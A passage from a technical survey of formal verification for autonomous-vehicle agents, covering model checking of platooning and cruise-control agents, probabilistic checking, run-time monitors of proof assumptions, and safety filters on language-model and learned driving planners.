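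This saving limits the result, which, as Kamali and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't cover completely unexpected inputs. In one possible example, the agent has switched on speed control and just learned that it is close enough, but the vehicle ahead pulls away before the agent selects its next plan. None of the six plans they print covers a car that has speed control on, steering control off and too large a gap. Unless the rest of the program handles this case, the agent has a goal but no applicable plan.

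A mistake in the first version of the environment hid a serious flaw in the agent. The environment reported success whenever the agent asked for a lane change, so AJPF could not reveal that the agent had no plans for a failed one. The team discovered the problem in simulation and corrected both the environment and the agent. This was the reverse of the satellite study, where model checking had found errors that testing missed.

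### Deriving a timed model from the agent

AJPF has no clock, and a check of several vehicles together would take far too long. Kamali and colleagues therefore replaced each agent with a much smaller automaton that describes only its inputs and outputs. They derived it as follows:

1. They ran AJPF on the agent and recorded every state it reached.
2. They deleted the beliefs and intentions that only the agent itself uses. This left 22 beliefs, actions and messages that the agent exchanges with its vehicle or the leader.
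3. They removed states that now contained nothing, and connected the states on either side.
4. They merged states with the same contents and the same next states.
5. They applied two further merging rules until the number of states stopped falling.

| Stage | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF's record of the agent | 1,396 | 2,361 |
| After removing empty states and merging duplicates | 174 | 519 |
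| After applying the further rules once | 89 | 560 |
| After repeating them | 34 | Not reported |
| Final UPPAAL automaton | 29 | Not reported |

An algorithm performs the reductions, but the team drew the final automaton by hand. AJPF records a state at the end of each reasoning cycle, so one state may contain both a new belief and the action that follows it, but UPPAAL needs these as separate steps.

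The team then added times, based on an engineering analysis of the controllers. A lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds. Opening a gap, closing a gap, and closing up on the vehicle ahead each take 5 to 15 seconds. Switching steering control on or off happens immediately. These values are parameters, so engineers can change them for another type of vehicle.

### What UPPAAL proved about the platoon

The UPPAAL model has a leader and three followers. Each follower consists of an agent automaton and a second automaton for the vehicle and its surroundings. Kamali and colleagues verified the following properties, among others:

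- When a car has the leader's agreement to join in front of another vehicle, that vehicle has already opened the gap.
- A request to join in front of a vehicle always leads to that vehicle opening the gap.
- When the car has finished joining, the vehicle behind it has closed the gap again.
- If a car finishes joining, it has taken between 50 and 90 seconds.
- If a car finishes leaving, it has taken between 30 and 50 seconds.

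The first property adds an important guarantee missing from the AJPF result. AJPF showed that the agent waits for the leader's agreement, and UPPAAL showed that the leader agrees only when there is room. The checks took less than three seconds. Kamali and colleagues attribute this speed to the leader handling one request at a time, which leaves few possible orders of events.

The time limits don't follow from the published step times alone. Joining in the middle involves opening the gap, changing lane, closing up and closing the gap. The shortest and longest times for these steps add up to 30 and 70 seconds, but the published limits are 50 and 90. For leaving, the totals are 20 and 40 seconds, but the published limits are 30 and 50. Both published ranges fit if every step takes five seconds longer. The extra time may represent messages, which the model also includes, but Kamali and colleagues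 don't explain it. An engineer who wanted to use the limits would need to examine the full model.

The two time properties also don't guarantee that a car will finish its manoeuvre. In the model, the driver of a joining car may fail to change lane in time. The leader then receives no acknowledgement, tells the vehicle behind to close the gap and becomes available for the next request. The joining property still holds in this case because the car never joined.

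The model assumes that every message arrives. Kamali and colleagues argue that a platoon must dissolve if communication becomes unreliable. But the verified agent has no procedures for dissolving the platoon or handling delayed messages, because adding them made the program so large that AJPF could not verify any property. This gap is serious because late messages are especially dangerous when vehicles travel about five metres apart.

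### Why the two results can be combined

Kamali and colleagues give a theorem, with a sketch of its proof, that connects the AJPF and UPPAAL results. For a platoon with two vehicles, suppose that:

- each agent program has the required belief properties when AJPF runs it with *untimed* models of its vehicle and of the communications, and
- the platoon has the required timing properties when UPPAAL checks the *timed* models of the vehicles and communications, with each agent replaced by its input-output automaton.

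Then the complete system, with the real agents and the timed models, has both sets of properties.

For the belief properties, the argument is that removing a time limit only adds possible behaviours. A lane change that must finish within 25 seconds can finish at any time in the untimed model. The untimed models are therefore over-approximations, so whatever AJPF proves about the agent's choices with them also holds with the timed models. For the timing properties, the argument is that the agent contains no clocks and its reasoning takes no time. If the small automaton has the same inputs and outputs as the agent, replacing the agent with it doesn't change when anything happens.

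This works only if no single requirement mixes belief and time. "The car finishes within five seconds, and the agent believes it has started" is allowed because each tool can check one half. "Within five seconds, the agent believes it has started" is not allowed because it puts a time limit on a belief, so it can't be split between the tools.

The assumption that the agent reasons instantly is reasonable for a platoon whose quickest physical manoeuvre takes five seconds, but it would be poor for emergency braking, where reasoning uses up part of a short reaction time.

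The theorem also requires the models to be over-approximations, which include every behaviour that could really occur. In the early environment, lane changes always succeeded, so the theorem did not apply to it. Drawing the automaton by hand could also introduce errors. For the preprint, the team wrote formulas describing the order of events in their UPPAAL automata and used AJPF to verify them on the agent code. This ties the automata to the code more firmly than the hand-compiled list in Alves and colleagues' junction study, but only for the behaviour that the formulas describe.

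Neither tool checked the controllers. The team tested the complete system by having the agents and their MATLAB controllers drive cars in the racing simulator TORCS. The same agent code drove the three small rovers mentioned earlier. The simulation relies on a physical model of the cars, but the team cites separate analyses that found the controllers tolerate differences between that model and a real vehicle.

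A later paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), adds spatial properties to the verification of the same platoon. It reuses the earlier results for unchanged components, so only new ones need checking.

### An agent designed for probabilistic checking

In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016) of the University of Sheffield present the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), which they designed to be easy to turn into a probabilistic model. LISA is based on Jason, the BDI language descended from AgentSpeak.

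The simplest model that PRISM accepts is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of states and the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state. A Jason agent is awkward to model this way because it handles one event and takes one action per turn, so the model has to track which events and plans are waiting and how the agent picks the next one. A LISA agent instead handles all new events in the same turn and advances every active plan by one step. LISA also treats goals as beliefs, which leaves fewer kinds of data to model.

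In a second paper, *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), the same researchers define a state of the agent as its current beliefs, its new events and its position in each plan. They then prove two theorems:

- If all plans have different triggering conditions, a Markov chain can represent the agent.
- Otherwise, a Markov decision process can. This is a model with choices as well as chances, and PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probabilities over all the ways of making the choices.

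A triggering condition here includes both the event and the guard. Read literally, the first theorem's assumption is too weak, because two plans can have different guards that are true at the same time, as happened in Alves and colleagues' early junction program. The proof requires that no event ever makes two plans applicable at once. The single-lane cruise-control agent's plans would meet this requirement.

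The programmer writes the plans in sEnglish, a structured form of English. For each percept and each action's report of its outcome, the programmer adds a probability and an estimate of how many reasoning cycles it takes to arrive. A script then produces the PRISM model in a few hundredths of a second.

The example is an unmanned boat that searches an area of sea for mines. The program has 10 plans and 4 percepts. In the printed fragment, the probability of rough seas is 0.5. When the boat asks its operators for instructions, there is a 0.6 probability that they tell it to continue and a 0.4 probability that they tell it to abort. Izzo and colleagues wrote one version for each kind of model.

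| | Markov chain | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| States | 157,072 | 270,268 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to answer the question | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Probability of completing the mission within 100 steps | 0.639 | At least 0.636 |

AJPF could show at most that some runs complete the mission and others don't. PRISM calculates the probability of completing it, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to send the boat but depends on the programmer's estimates. If the real operators abort more often than the programmer estimated, the true probability will be lower.

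The boat can also use the model during the mission. Building the model takes most of the time, and PRISM can then run new queries from the boat's current state. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, a boat explores two areas with limited fuel, using one unit per block in good weather and two in bad. If the weather turns bad in one area, the boat can carry on there or use a unit of fuel to move to the other. PRISM calculates the probability of finishing the mission after each choice, and the agent takes the one with the higher probability. This replaces Gwendolen's default, which is to decide such cases by the order of the plans in the file.

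### A self-driving vehicle in a car park

Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, applied LISA to a small electric vehicle, a Tata Ace, that searches a car park for a free space. They built the system both in simulation and on a real vehicle. The vehicle normally drives at 5 mph. It slows to 2 mph if anything moving comes within 6 metres in front or 2 metres on another side, and stops if the object comes within 3 metres in front or 1 metre elsewhere.

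Before the vehicle drives, the model checker MCMAS examines the agent's rules for two kinds of fault. These rules connect what the agent senses with predicted events and actions. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016), which gives the background to this step, treats the rules as a system of true-or-false variables that the agent updates repeatedly. It also describes a compact representation that makes checking fast enough for a working robot.

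Rules are inconsistent if they can make the same statement true and false at once. For example, one rule might make the vehicle proceed when it sees a free space, and another might keep it from proceeding when a pedestrian is near. These rules conflict if a pedestrian is standing next to a free space.

Rules are unstable if the agent can apply them forever without settling on an answer. Suppose moving creates a risk of collision, a risk makes the vehicle stop, stopping removes the risk, and the absence of risk makes it move. An agent that keeps applying these rules will alternate between deciding to move and deciding to stop, without acting on either decision.

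MCMAS took 0.038 seconds to check a model with just over a million reachable states. The check is useful because people easily miss conflicts in a long list of rules, and MCMAS produces a counterexample when it finds one. But consistency is a much weaker requirement than safety, because rules under which the vehicle never brakes for anyone could still be consistent and stable.

PRISM runs while the vehicle is driving. In the published scenario, the vehicle has to pass between a pedestrian and a car that are both coming towards it. The agent models the possible movements of each.

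| | Most likely | Next | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Keeps to the same path (0.6) | Moves behind the oncoming car (0.3) | Stops (0.1) |
| Oncoming car | Slows down (0.6) | Keeps its speed (0.3) | Stops (0.1) |

Later steps branch again with their own probabilities. The team based the models on its own observations in car parks and on JAAD, a dataset of how pedestrians and drivers react to vehicles. The models are probabilistic timed programs, which add clocks to a Markov decision process. Each movement takes one to two units of time, and PRISM searches for the timing that gives the worst result.

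The vehicle should stay at least one metre from the pedestrian and from the car. PRISM calculated the highest probability of breaking this rule on the planned path.

| | States | Checking time | Highest probability of coming within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,238 | 0.036 s | 0.252 |
| Oncoming car | 659 | 0.019 s | 0.003 |

Al-Nuaimi and colleagues label the last column as the probability of a collision, but the formula concerns the one-metre distance. The figure of 0.252 is a worst case over timings, for a path that the agent can still change, and the rule about stopping within three metres also applies. It therefore doesn't mean that the vehicle would hit one pedestrian in four. However, the printed formula counts the distance as too small only if the two positions differ in both coordinates, so it leaves out identical positions, which are actual collisions. If PRISM used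 the formula as printed, the true figures could be higher.

The agent updates its models every 100 milliseconds, and the two checks together take 55 milliseconds. The reported times may not include building the models, which took most of the time in the boat example, although the models here are far smaller. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues don't report the probability for a revised path, so the example is better evidence that PRISM can run quickly enough than that its results make the vehicle safer.

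### A model of the agent or the running program

AJPF checks the agent program itself by running it, which Kamali and colleagues consider important for certification. For a LISA agent, PRISM instead checks a model that a translator produces from the program text. If the translator handled some kind of plan wrongly, PRISM's results would be correct, but for a slightly different agent. The theorems show that a suitable model exists but don't show that the translator always produces it.

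In return, the user gets answers in seconds and can ask about likelihoods. But Izzo and colleagues were free to simplify the language, whereas someone with an existing Gwendolen program would have to rewrite it for LISA.

AJPF can also export its results to other model checkers. Izzo and colleagues cite work by Dennis, Fisher and Webster that modified AJPF to write its results in the input languages of PRISM and of Spin, a model checker for properties over time. Dennis has since included tutorials on both exports in the MCAPL manual, along with one on agents with probabilistic behaviour. AJPF's search is as slow as before, but PRISM then calculates probabilities for a model built from the program's actual behaviour. The user generally has to specify the input probabilities in the environment they write.

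### One decision and a hundred

A small invented example shows what such calculations involve. Suppose that each time an agent makes a decision, the percept it relies on is correct with a probability of 0.98, and the action it chooses succeeds with a probability of 0.98. The agent itself always chooses correctly given its beliefs, as AJPF might have proved. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the probability that one decision turns out well is:

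0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604

For 100 independent decisions, the probability that all of them turn out well is:

0.9604¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

So the chance of a drive without any failure is less than 2%, even though every part works 98% of the time and the agent never makes a mistake. On average, about four of the 100 decisions go wrong. Most of these failures may be harmless, such as a missed chance to accelerate. For a 98% chance of no failures in all 100 decisions, no more than about one decision in 5,000 could go wrong.

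### Faults with a common cause

The calculation assumes that each percept is as likely to be correct after an error as after a success. But sensor errors often come in runs, as when the network keeps missing a dark car or mud gets on a camera.

Suppose the camera is either clean, in which case every percept is correct, or dirty, in which case every percept is wrong. It is dirty 2% of the time, so each percept is still correct with a probability of 0.98. In one version, the camera stays in the same condition for the whole drive. In another, its condition can change between decisions, and a dirty spell lasts ten decisions on average. Actions still fail independently.

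| | Independent errors | Dirty spells of ten decisions on average | Dirty or clean for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given decision turns out well | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| All 100 decisions turn out well | 1.8% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Five given percepts in a row are all wrong | 1 in 312 million | 1.3% | 2.0% |

A test that measured only how often the percept was correct could not distinguish these cases, because the first row is the same for all three. Assuming that errors are independent makes an error-free drive look less likely than it is, because clustered errors affect fewer drives. It also makes a long run of errors look practically impossible. The second mistake is much more dangerous, because a vehicle can usually recover from one wrong percept about the gap ahead, but five in a row may leave no time to brake.

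The same problem affects backup sensors. If two cameras each fail 2% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 0.04% of the time. If low sun causes all their failures by blinding both at once, the figure is 2%, and the second camera does not reduce it. Failures of percepts and actions can also share a cause, such as snow that covers the camera and lengthens the braking distance.

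Markov chains can represent all of this if the modeller includes the cause. The middle column comes from a chain with two states, clean and dirty, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Izzo and colleagues give one theorem for a LISA agent whose percepts and action reports are independent, and another in which models of the environment and the human operators can make them depend on each other. In the probabilistic version of the language, a programmer can also make one percept depend on other percepts or on the agent's own notes. A dirty lens is neither a percept nor a note unless the agent can detect it, so the modeller may have to add it to the PRISM model separately.

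Finding the right probabilities is harder than adding the state. Engineers would have to measure how long bad spells last and which sensors fail together, in the places and weather where the vehicle will drive.

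## Checking assumptions and decisions while the vehicle drives

A run-time monitor checks a stated condition while the system runs and reports when the condition fails. It can sometimes show that an assumption still holds on a particular drive, which measurements made before deployment can't do. Engineers can use a monitor to check the environment assumptions behind a proof, or to check the vehicle's decisions before it acts on them. They can check decisions this way even if no one has verified the decision-maker, which may be a neural network or a language model.

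### One description for the model checker and the monitor

Letting every percept vary freely can make AJPF's search take too long, so programmers add assumptions, for example that the driver never presses both pedals at once. If the driver presses both, the proof no longer applies, and the car keeps driving without giving any warning.

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to detect when a car has left the conditions that its proof covers. The programmer writes the proof's assumptions once, and software uses them to generate both the Java environment that supplies percepts to AJPF and a monitor that checks the real percepts during a drive and reports any that violate the assumptions.

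The assumptions take the form of trace expressions, which define the sequences of events that may occur. An event is a shared belief that the abstraction engine adds or removes, or a command from the agent. The following example states that the driver accelerates only when the gap is safe. It is a simplified version of one that Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*:

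`Unsafe = bel(safe) : Clear`

`Clear = (bel(driver_accelerates) : Pressed) ∨ (not_bel(safe) : Unsafe)`

`Pressed = not_bel(driver_accelerates) : Clear`

`bel` marks a belief that the engine adds, and `not_bel` marks one that it removes. A colon means that the event on the left occurs and then the expression on the right applies, and ∨ separates alternatives. The monitor starts in `Unsafe` and compares each event with the current expression. If `safe` appears, the monitor moves to `Clear`, and from there to `Pressed` when the driver accelerates. `Unsafe` does not include `driver_accelerates` as an option, so the monitor reports an error if the driver accelerates before `safe` has appeared.

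Other operators interleave two expressions, require both to hold, or restrict an expression to the events it concerns. Trace expressions can also describe patterns that ordinary temporal logic can't, such as a rover leaving exactly as many soil samples at its base as it collected, though the car example doesn't need such patterns.

Because trace expressions are hard to read, the 2021 version adds a simpler language that a compiler translates into them. The language has three kinds of constraint. A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds, a "before" constraint fixes the order in which two events first occur, and a "cause" constraint links a command to its expected result. The three lines above become one sentence: when the car believes `driver_accelerates`, it believes `safe`.

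The sentence is stricter than it sounds because `Pressed` has no option for losing `safe`. The monitor therefore also reports a violation if the car in front slows down while the driver is accelerating, however quickly the driver reacts. This is common in traffic, so the monitor would raise many alarms and the proof would cover less ordinary driving than a reader might expect.

### The car example

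Ferrando and colleagues used a slightly different cruise-control agent, which also records whether it is accelerating or braking. They checked this property:

□ (B safe → □ ◇ (B safe ∨ B braking))

Once the agent has believed that the gap is safe, at every later point it either believes or will eventually believe that the gap is safe or that it is braking. The agent itself adds `braking` to its beliefs just before it sends the command, so this property doesn't show that the brakes work.

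The two 2018 papers report the check first with all four percepts varying freely and then under two assumptions, that the driver never presses both pedals and that the driver accelerates only when the gap is safe. The first row of the table comes from the shorter paper, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*.

| Version | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
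| Short paper, 2018 | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
| Full paper, 2018 | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Journal paper, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |

The assumptions cut the number of states to between 34% and 40% of the original and the time to between 25% and 38%. In a second example, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, AJPF ran out of memory without the assumptions. With them, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states.

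The 2021 car example replaces the assumption about pressing both pedals with one that is harder to defend. It requires the agent to perceive `driver_accelerates` before it first perceives `at_speed_limit`. Ferrando and colleagues explain this to mean that a car must accelerate before it can reach the limit. But `driver_accelerates` refers only to the driver's pedal, and a cruise control is supposed to reach the limit without the driver's help. The assumption excludes drives where this happens from the check, and the monitor would report them as violations.

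To show what the monitor is for, the team changed the agent so that it lets the driver accelerate when the gap is unsafe and does not brake against the driver's wishes. The property is now false if percepts vary freely, because a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the agent from ever braking. It is still true under the assumption that the driver accelerates only when the gap is safe, so AJPF verified an agent that could let the vehicle crash if the driver broke that assumption.

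The team then ran this agent in a motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. When the driver accelerated, the monitor logged an error naming the event and the expression it violated. This convincingly shows that the monitor can detect a false assumption, but the monitor did not prevent the crash because it only logged the error.

During testing, logging the violation is enough. The programmer can then drop or weaken the assumption, run AJPF again and repeat the test. For a car in service, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or reasoning again about whether the car is still safe. They leave open how to distinguish dangerous violations from harmless ones, such as a driver briefly touching both pedals.

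### Where the two generated programs can differ

The method only works if AJPF has tried everything that the monitor accepts. The printed rule for generating percepts in the full 2018 paper does not ensure this. When two percepts exclude each other, the environment should supply at most one, but the rule requires exactly one. Taken literally, the rule omits the case where the driver presses neither pedal.

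Under the two assumptions, 10 of the 16 combinations of percepts are possible, but the printed rule produces only 4. The missing combinations include a safe gap with neither pedal pressed. This is the normal situation for a cruise control and the only one in which the agent accelerates for its own goal. The monitor accepts this situation, so it would not warn that AJPF had never checked it.

This may be an error in the formula rather than the software. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) published the environments generated for the short paper in a data collection of the same title, so a reader could check them. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet proved that the environments match the trace expressions.

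Percepts may also change at different times on the road than in the Java environment, where they change only when the agent acts or sleeps. The 2021 trace expression allows beliefs to change at any point between commands, so the monitor would not report a percept that changed halfway through a plan, a case AJPF did not check. This matters less for the cruise-control agent described earlier, which sends `accelerate` as the first step of a plan. Ferrando and colleagues' agent updates two beliefs before it sends the command for its own goal, and could lose `safe` in between.

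### What the monitor can't detect

The monitor gets all its information about the road from the abstraction engine's percepts. If a dirty camera leads the engine to report `safe` when the gap is too small, and the driver then accelerates, the monitor accepts both events. The driver has physically broken the assumption, but the percepts are consistent with it. The assumption that `safe` is true when the agent believes it therefore needs separate evidence, or a second sensor whose readings the monitor can compare with the camera's.

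A "cause" constraint comes closer to checking what happens in the world, because it compares a command with a report of its result. In the rover example, the team made the mast fail to open after the agent commanded it to. The monitor reported the failure only when the agent sent its next command, to turn the wheels, because until then the report about the mast might still have arrived.

This could be far too late for a car. The original cruise-control agent sends `brake` once and may then send nothing for a long time. If the brakes failed, the monitor would not detect a violation of the constraint that braking slows the car until the next event that the constraint forbids. It would need a deadline, such as half a second, to catch the fault in time. Ferrando and colleagues mention an extension that adds time to trace expressions but do not use it in these examples.

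Several of the progress results for BDI agents assume that something will "eventually" happen. A monitor can't show that such an assumption is false, because the assumption has no deadline. Engineers would have to replace "eventually" with a time limit before a monitor could detect a violation.

The monitor needed little computing time, about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 milliseconds for the rover. Neither the time per event nor the memory use grew as the drive went on.

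### A verified agent that supervises a robot

The monitor described so far only reports problems, but a checker can also sit between an unverified component and the motors and replace the component's commands. The Safe-ROS robot's command interceptor, mentioned earlier, works this way.

Benjumea and colleagues divide the robot's software into a safety system and a part that handles routine work, including localisation, path planning and driving. The safety system contains small functions that each enforce one safety requirement. The nuclear and chemical industries call these safety instrumented functions. The prototype has only one such function, the Gwendolen agent that requests a stop when the robot is near an obstacle.

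This reverses the usual role of a BDI agent. The agent doesn't choose the robot's route or its next task, so its program can be very short, and changing the planner doesn't require verifying the agent again. The team started from a hazard analysis, wrote the requirement in structured English, used the FRET tool to translate it into temporal logic, and then checked the agent with AJPF.

In the tests, the robot's mission was to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In the laboratory, it stopped for every obstacle it detected within 5 centimetres, but the account gives no speeds or stopping distances, which matter at that range. At half a metre per second, the robot would cover 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the scan, the messages and the agent's reasoning took that long in total, the robot would reach the obstacle by the time the motors received the stop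 command.

The prototype's robot could also start moving again while an obstacle is still in front of it. The agent's plan runs when it gains the belief `too_close`, so it sends one request per approach, however long the obstacle stays there, and the interceptor lets the robot continue once no new requests arrive. The team reports no such incident, and the full software may prevent it, but the proofs about the agent and the interceptor don't rule it out. The agent could repeat its request for as long as it believes `too_close`, or the interceptor could wait for an explicit message that the way is clear.

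### Filtering a language model's decisions

The same arrangement could supervise a decision-maker that nobody could verify directly. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies it to a large language model that chooses driving actions. Such a model can respond to many kinds of situations, but it may misread the scene or propose a manoeuvre that the car can't perform.

The system works in a cycle:

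1. Software describes the scene in words, including the car's speed, the lanes and the vehicles nearby.
2. The language model returns a ranked list of actions. Each one pairs a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as stopping while staying in the current lane.
3. The software translates each action into a temporal logic formula and adds formalised traffic rules.
4. Reachability analysis calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users.
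5. If this set becomes empty at any time step, the software rejects the action and tries the next.
6. The car executes the first action that passes, or a motion planner looks for a trajectory within the calculated set. If no action passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

Suppose the model's first choice is to move left, but a van is approaching in the left lane. Every path that completes the lane change within the time considered would overlap with the van's predicted position, so the set becomes empty and the software rejects the action.

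Lin and colleagues tested the system with ready-made and specially trained language models, including in simulations where the car's decisions affected what happened next. They report that the system's actions are provably safe, and lawful where possible, even in dense traffic.

Passing the reachability test means that the analysis hasn't ruled an action out. For the action to be "provably safe", a motion planner must also find a concrete safe trajectory or have a fail-safe one in reserve. This is because the exact set of reachable states is generally too hard to compute, so the software calculates a slightly larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set is empty, no compliant trajectory exists and the software is right to reject the action. But the exact set can be empty even when the larger one isn't. For example, a gap between two lorries could look just reachable in the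 approximation but need sharper steering than the car can manage.

Over-approximation makes AJPF's test harder for the agent to pass, because the extra behaviours belong to the environment, but it makes an action easier to accept in SanDRA's test, where the extra states belong to the car itself.

The check also depends on how the software predicts other traffic. In simulations, Lin and colleagues tried predicting either the most likely movement of each vehicle or a set of possible movements. With the first method, an action that passes the check may be dangerous if the van accelerates unexpectedly. The second protects against every movement in the set, but it leaves the car less room, so more actions fail the check. Neither method helps with a cyclist the sensors missed, because the analysis takes the list of obstacles as given.

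The order of the list matters when the first choice fails. Lin and colleagues trained a model to return several actions by using a recorded driver's action as the top choice and filling the remaining places with other feasible actions at random. A model trained this way learns little about which second choice is sensible. The filter can reject a dangerous second choice, but it may accept a safe one that serves no purpose.

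### Scoring a learned planner's trajectories

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a checker for neural networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. These planners often do worse in unfamiliar situations. On Fail2Drive, a simulated test of rare situations, one planner completed 79% of familiar routes successfully but only 55% of their unfamiliar counterparts.

A separate detection system builds its own picture of the scene by comparing camera and laser data. A rule-based verifier then scores each trajectory the planner proposes on collisions, staying on the drivable surface, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. Additional rules cover situations such as a route that stays blocked. The car may follow only a trajectory that scores above a threshold and satisfies these rules.

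If the verifier rejects every proposal, a vision-language model selects a recovery manoeuvre from a fixed library, such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The software calculates a trajectory for the manoeuvre, and the verifier checks it by the same rules. After a rejection, the model can adjust the manoeuvre or try another. For instance, it might have the vehicle reverse first to make room for a turn.

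The checker improved the driving score and success rate of all three planners tested on Fail2Drive. Driving scores rose more on unfamiliar routes. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions, and collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. On a second benchmark, NavSafe-∞, task success also rose, but the ride became less comfortable. All tests were run in simulation, and the planners needed no retraining.

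Some of the improvement probably comes from better detection, since a collision rule is useful only if the object appears in the data. For Fail2Drive, the team added trained modules for pedestrians and stationary obstacles to the detection system, and *AutoAgent0* credits the refined scene data with most of the gains in cases where a planner had missed a pedestrian or an animal.

The checks have weaknesses that a proof would have to address. The verifier applies fixed rules to a scene that neural networks helped to construct. The system may delete a detection that it judges to be false, relying partly on a vision-language model. If it deleted the detection of a real pedestrian, the verifier could approve a trajectory through that person's position. The score also measures a trajectory's quality, including progress and lane keeping, so a score above the threshold does not prove that the car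 will avoid a collision.

### Proof before the drive or a filter during it

The two approaches check different things, as the following table shows.

| | BDI agent proved before use | Learned planner filtered during use |
|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | Every choice the agent can make in the modelled environment | One proposed action or trajectory at a time |
| What the result concerns | The agent's beliefs and commands | The car's predicted motion |
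| When engineers find a bad decision | Before the vehicle drives | During a simulation or a drive |
| Situations nobody planned for | The agent may have no suitable plan | The planner may propose something useful, if the filter accepts it |
| Computing during the drive | None for the proof | A new check in every cycle |
| Main assumptions | The list of percepts is complete and the beliefs are true | Detection and prediction are right, and a fallback is available |

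The proof gives better evidence about the decision-maker than the filter does. Verifying the acceleration property establishes that no sequence of modelled inputs makes the agent accelerate without believing `safe`. Even after a filter has approved a million actions, there is no such guarantee about the next action the planner will propose. But the filter checks that action before the car carries it out, including distances and speeds that the BDI proof leaves to other components.

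A learned planner is also more useful in a complicated city than an agent with seven plans. Writing and verifying enough plans for city driving would be a huge task, and verifying some small programs with AJPF was already difficult. A filter avoids this work because, like the monitors generated from controller proofs, it doesn't depend on how the planner reached its decision. A BDI agent could therefore use one too. The agent's proof would cover the reasons for a choice, and the filter would check whether the resulting motion fits the current traffic.

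There is little evidence from deployed vehicles of how well either approach works for verified BDI agents. Ferrando and colleagues note that engineers have connected agents like theirs to physical vehicles as well as simulators. The physical tests described so far involved small rovers, a laboratory robot, satellite test equipment and an electric vehicle in a car park. None of these studies reports a verified BDI agent driving on a public road, though a manufacturer could be using one without having published it.

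Engineers could learn from a traffic violation in service only if they could tell from the car's records which part had failed. For a filtered planner, the log would have to include the detected objects, the proposed action and the filter's decision.

### Whether a safe action remains

Detecting a problem helps only if the car can still respond safely, and that chance can disappear quickly. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A monitor reports a fault when a stationary obstacle is 120 metres ahead.

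| Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | Stops 15 m before the obstacle |
| 1 s | 30 m | Stops just at the obstacle |
| 2 s | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 17 m/s |
| 4 s | 120 m | Hits the obstacle at 30 m/s |

The monitor's half a millisecond makes no difference here, because the car covers only 1.5 centimetres in that time. The choice of fallback matters a great deal, because automatic braking might start within half a second, while a driver who has to look up, understand the alarm and take over could easily need longer than the one second available. Asking a language model for a recovery manoeuvre could also take too long, unless the car already has something safe to do while it waits.

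Handing over to the driver can also be the wrong response. In Ferrando and colleagues' simulated crash, the driver caused the danger by accelerating when the gap was unsafe, so returning control to the driver would achieve nothing. Braking would override the driver, and the team had changed the agent to avoid doing that. The designers would have to decide whether preventing a crash takes priority over leaving the driver in control.

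The fallback should not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If a monitor reports that both pedals seem to be pressed, the pedal sensors may be faulty, so an emergency plan that reads them is a poor choice. Programmers could check the emergency plans separately, in an environment that doesn't make this assumption. These plans are usually short, so AJPF may be able to search every combination of inputs even if it can't do so for the whole agent.

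Stopping is an obvious fallback, but it is unsafe in some places, such as motorways. *AutoAgent0* reports that in some cases the car avoided a collision but ended up stopped, because the library contained no acceptable way to continue. Stopping is better than crashing, but a car that stops whenever its checker cannot confirm that continuing is safe will often block traffic, and owners may want to switch the checker off.

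A planner can reduce the problem by preparing the fallback in advance. It accepts a new plan only if it has also found a safe way to stop from the end of that plan. If the next check fails or finishes late, the car carries out the stop it has already checked. That stop still relies on predictions about other traffic, so it may no longer be safe if another driver cuts in more closely than the predictions allowed for. Braking as hard as possible may then be the best action left.
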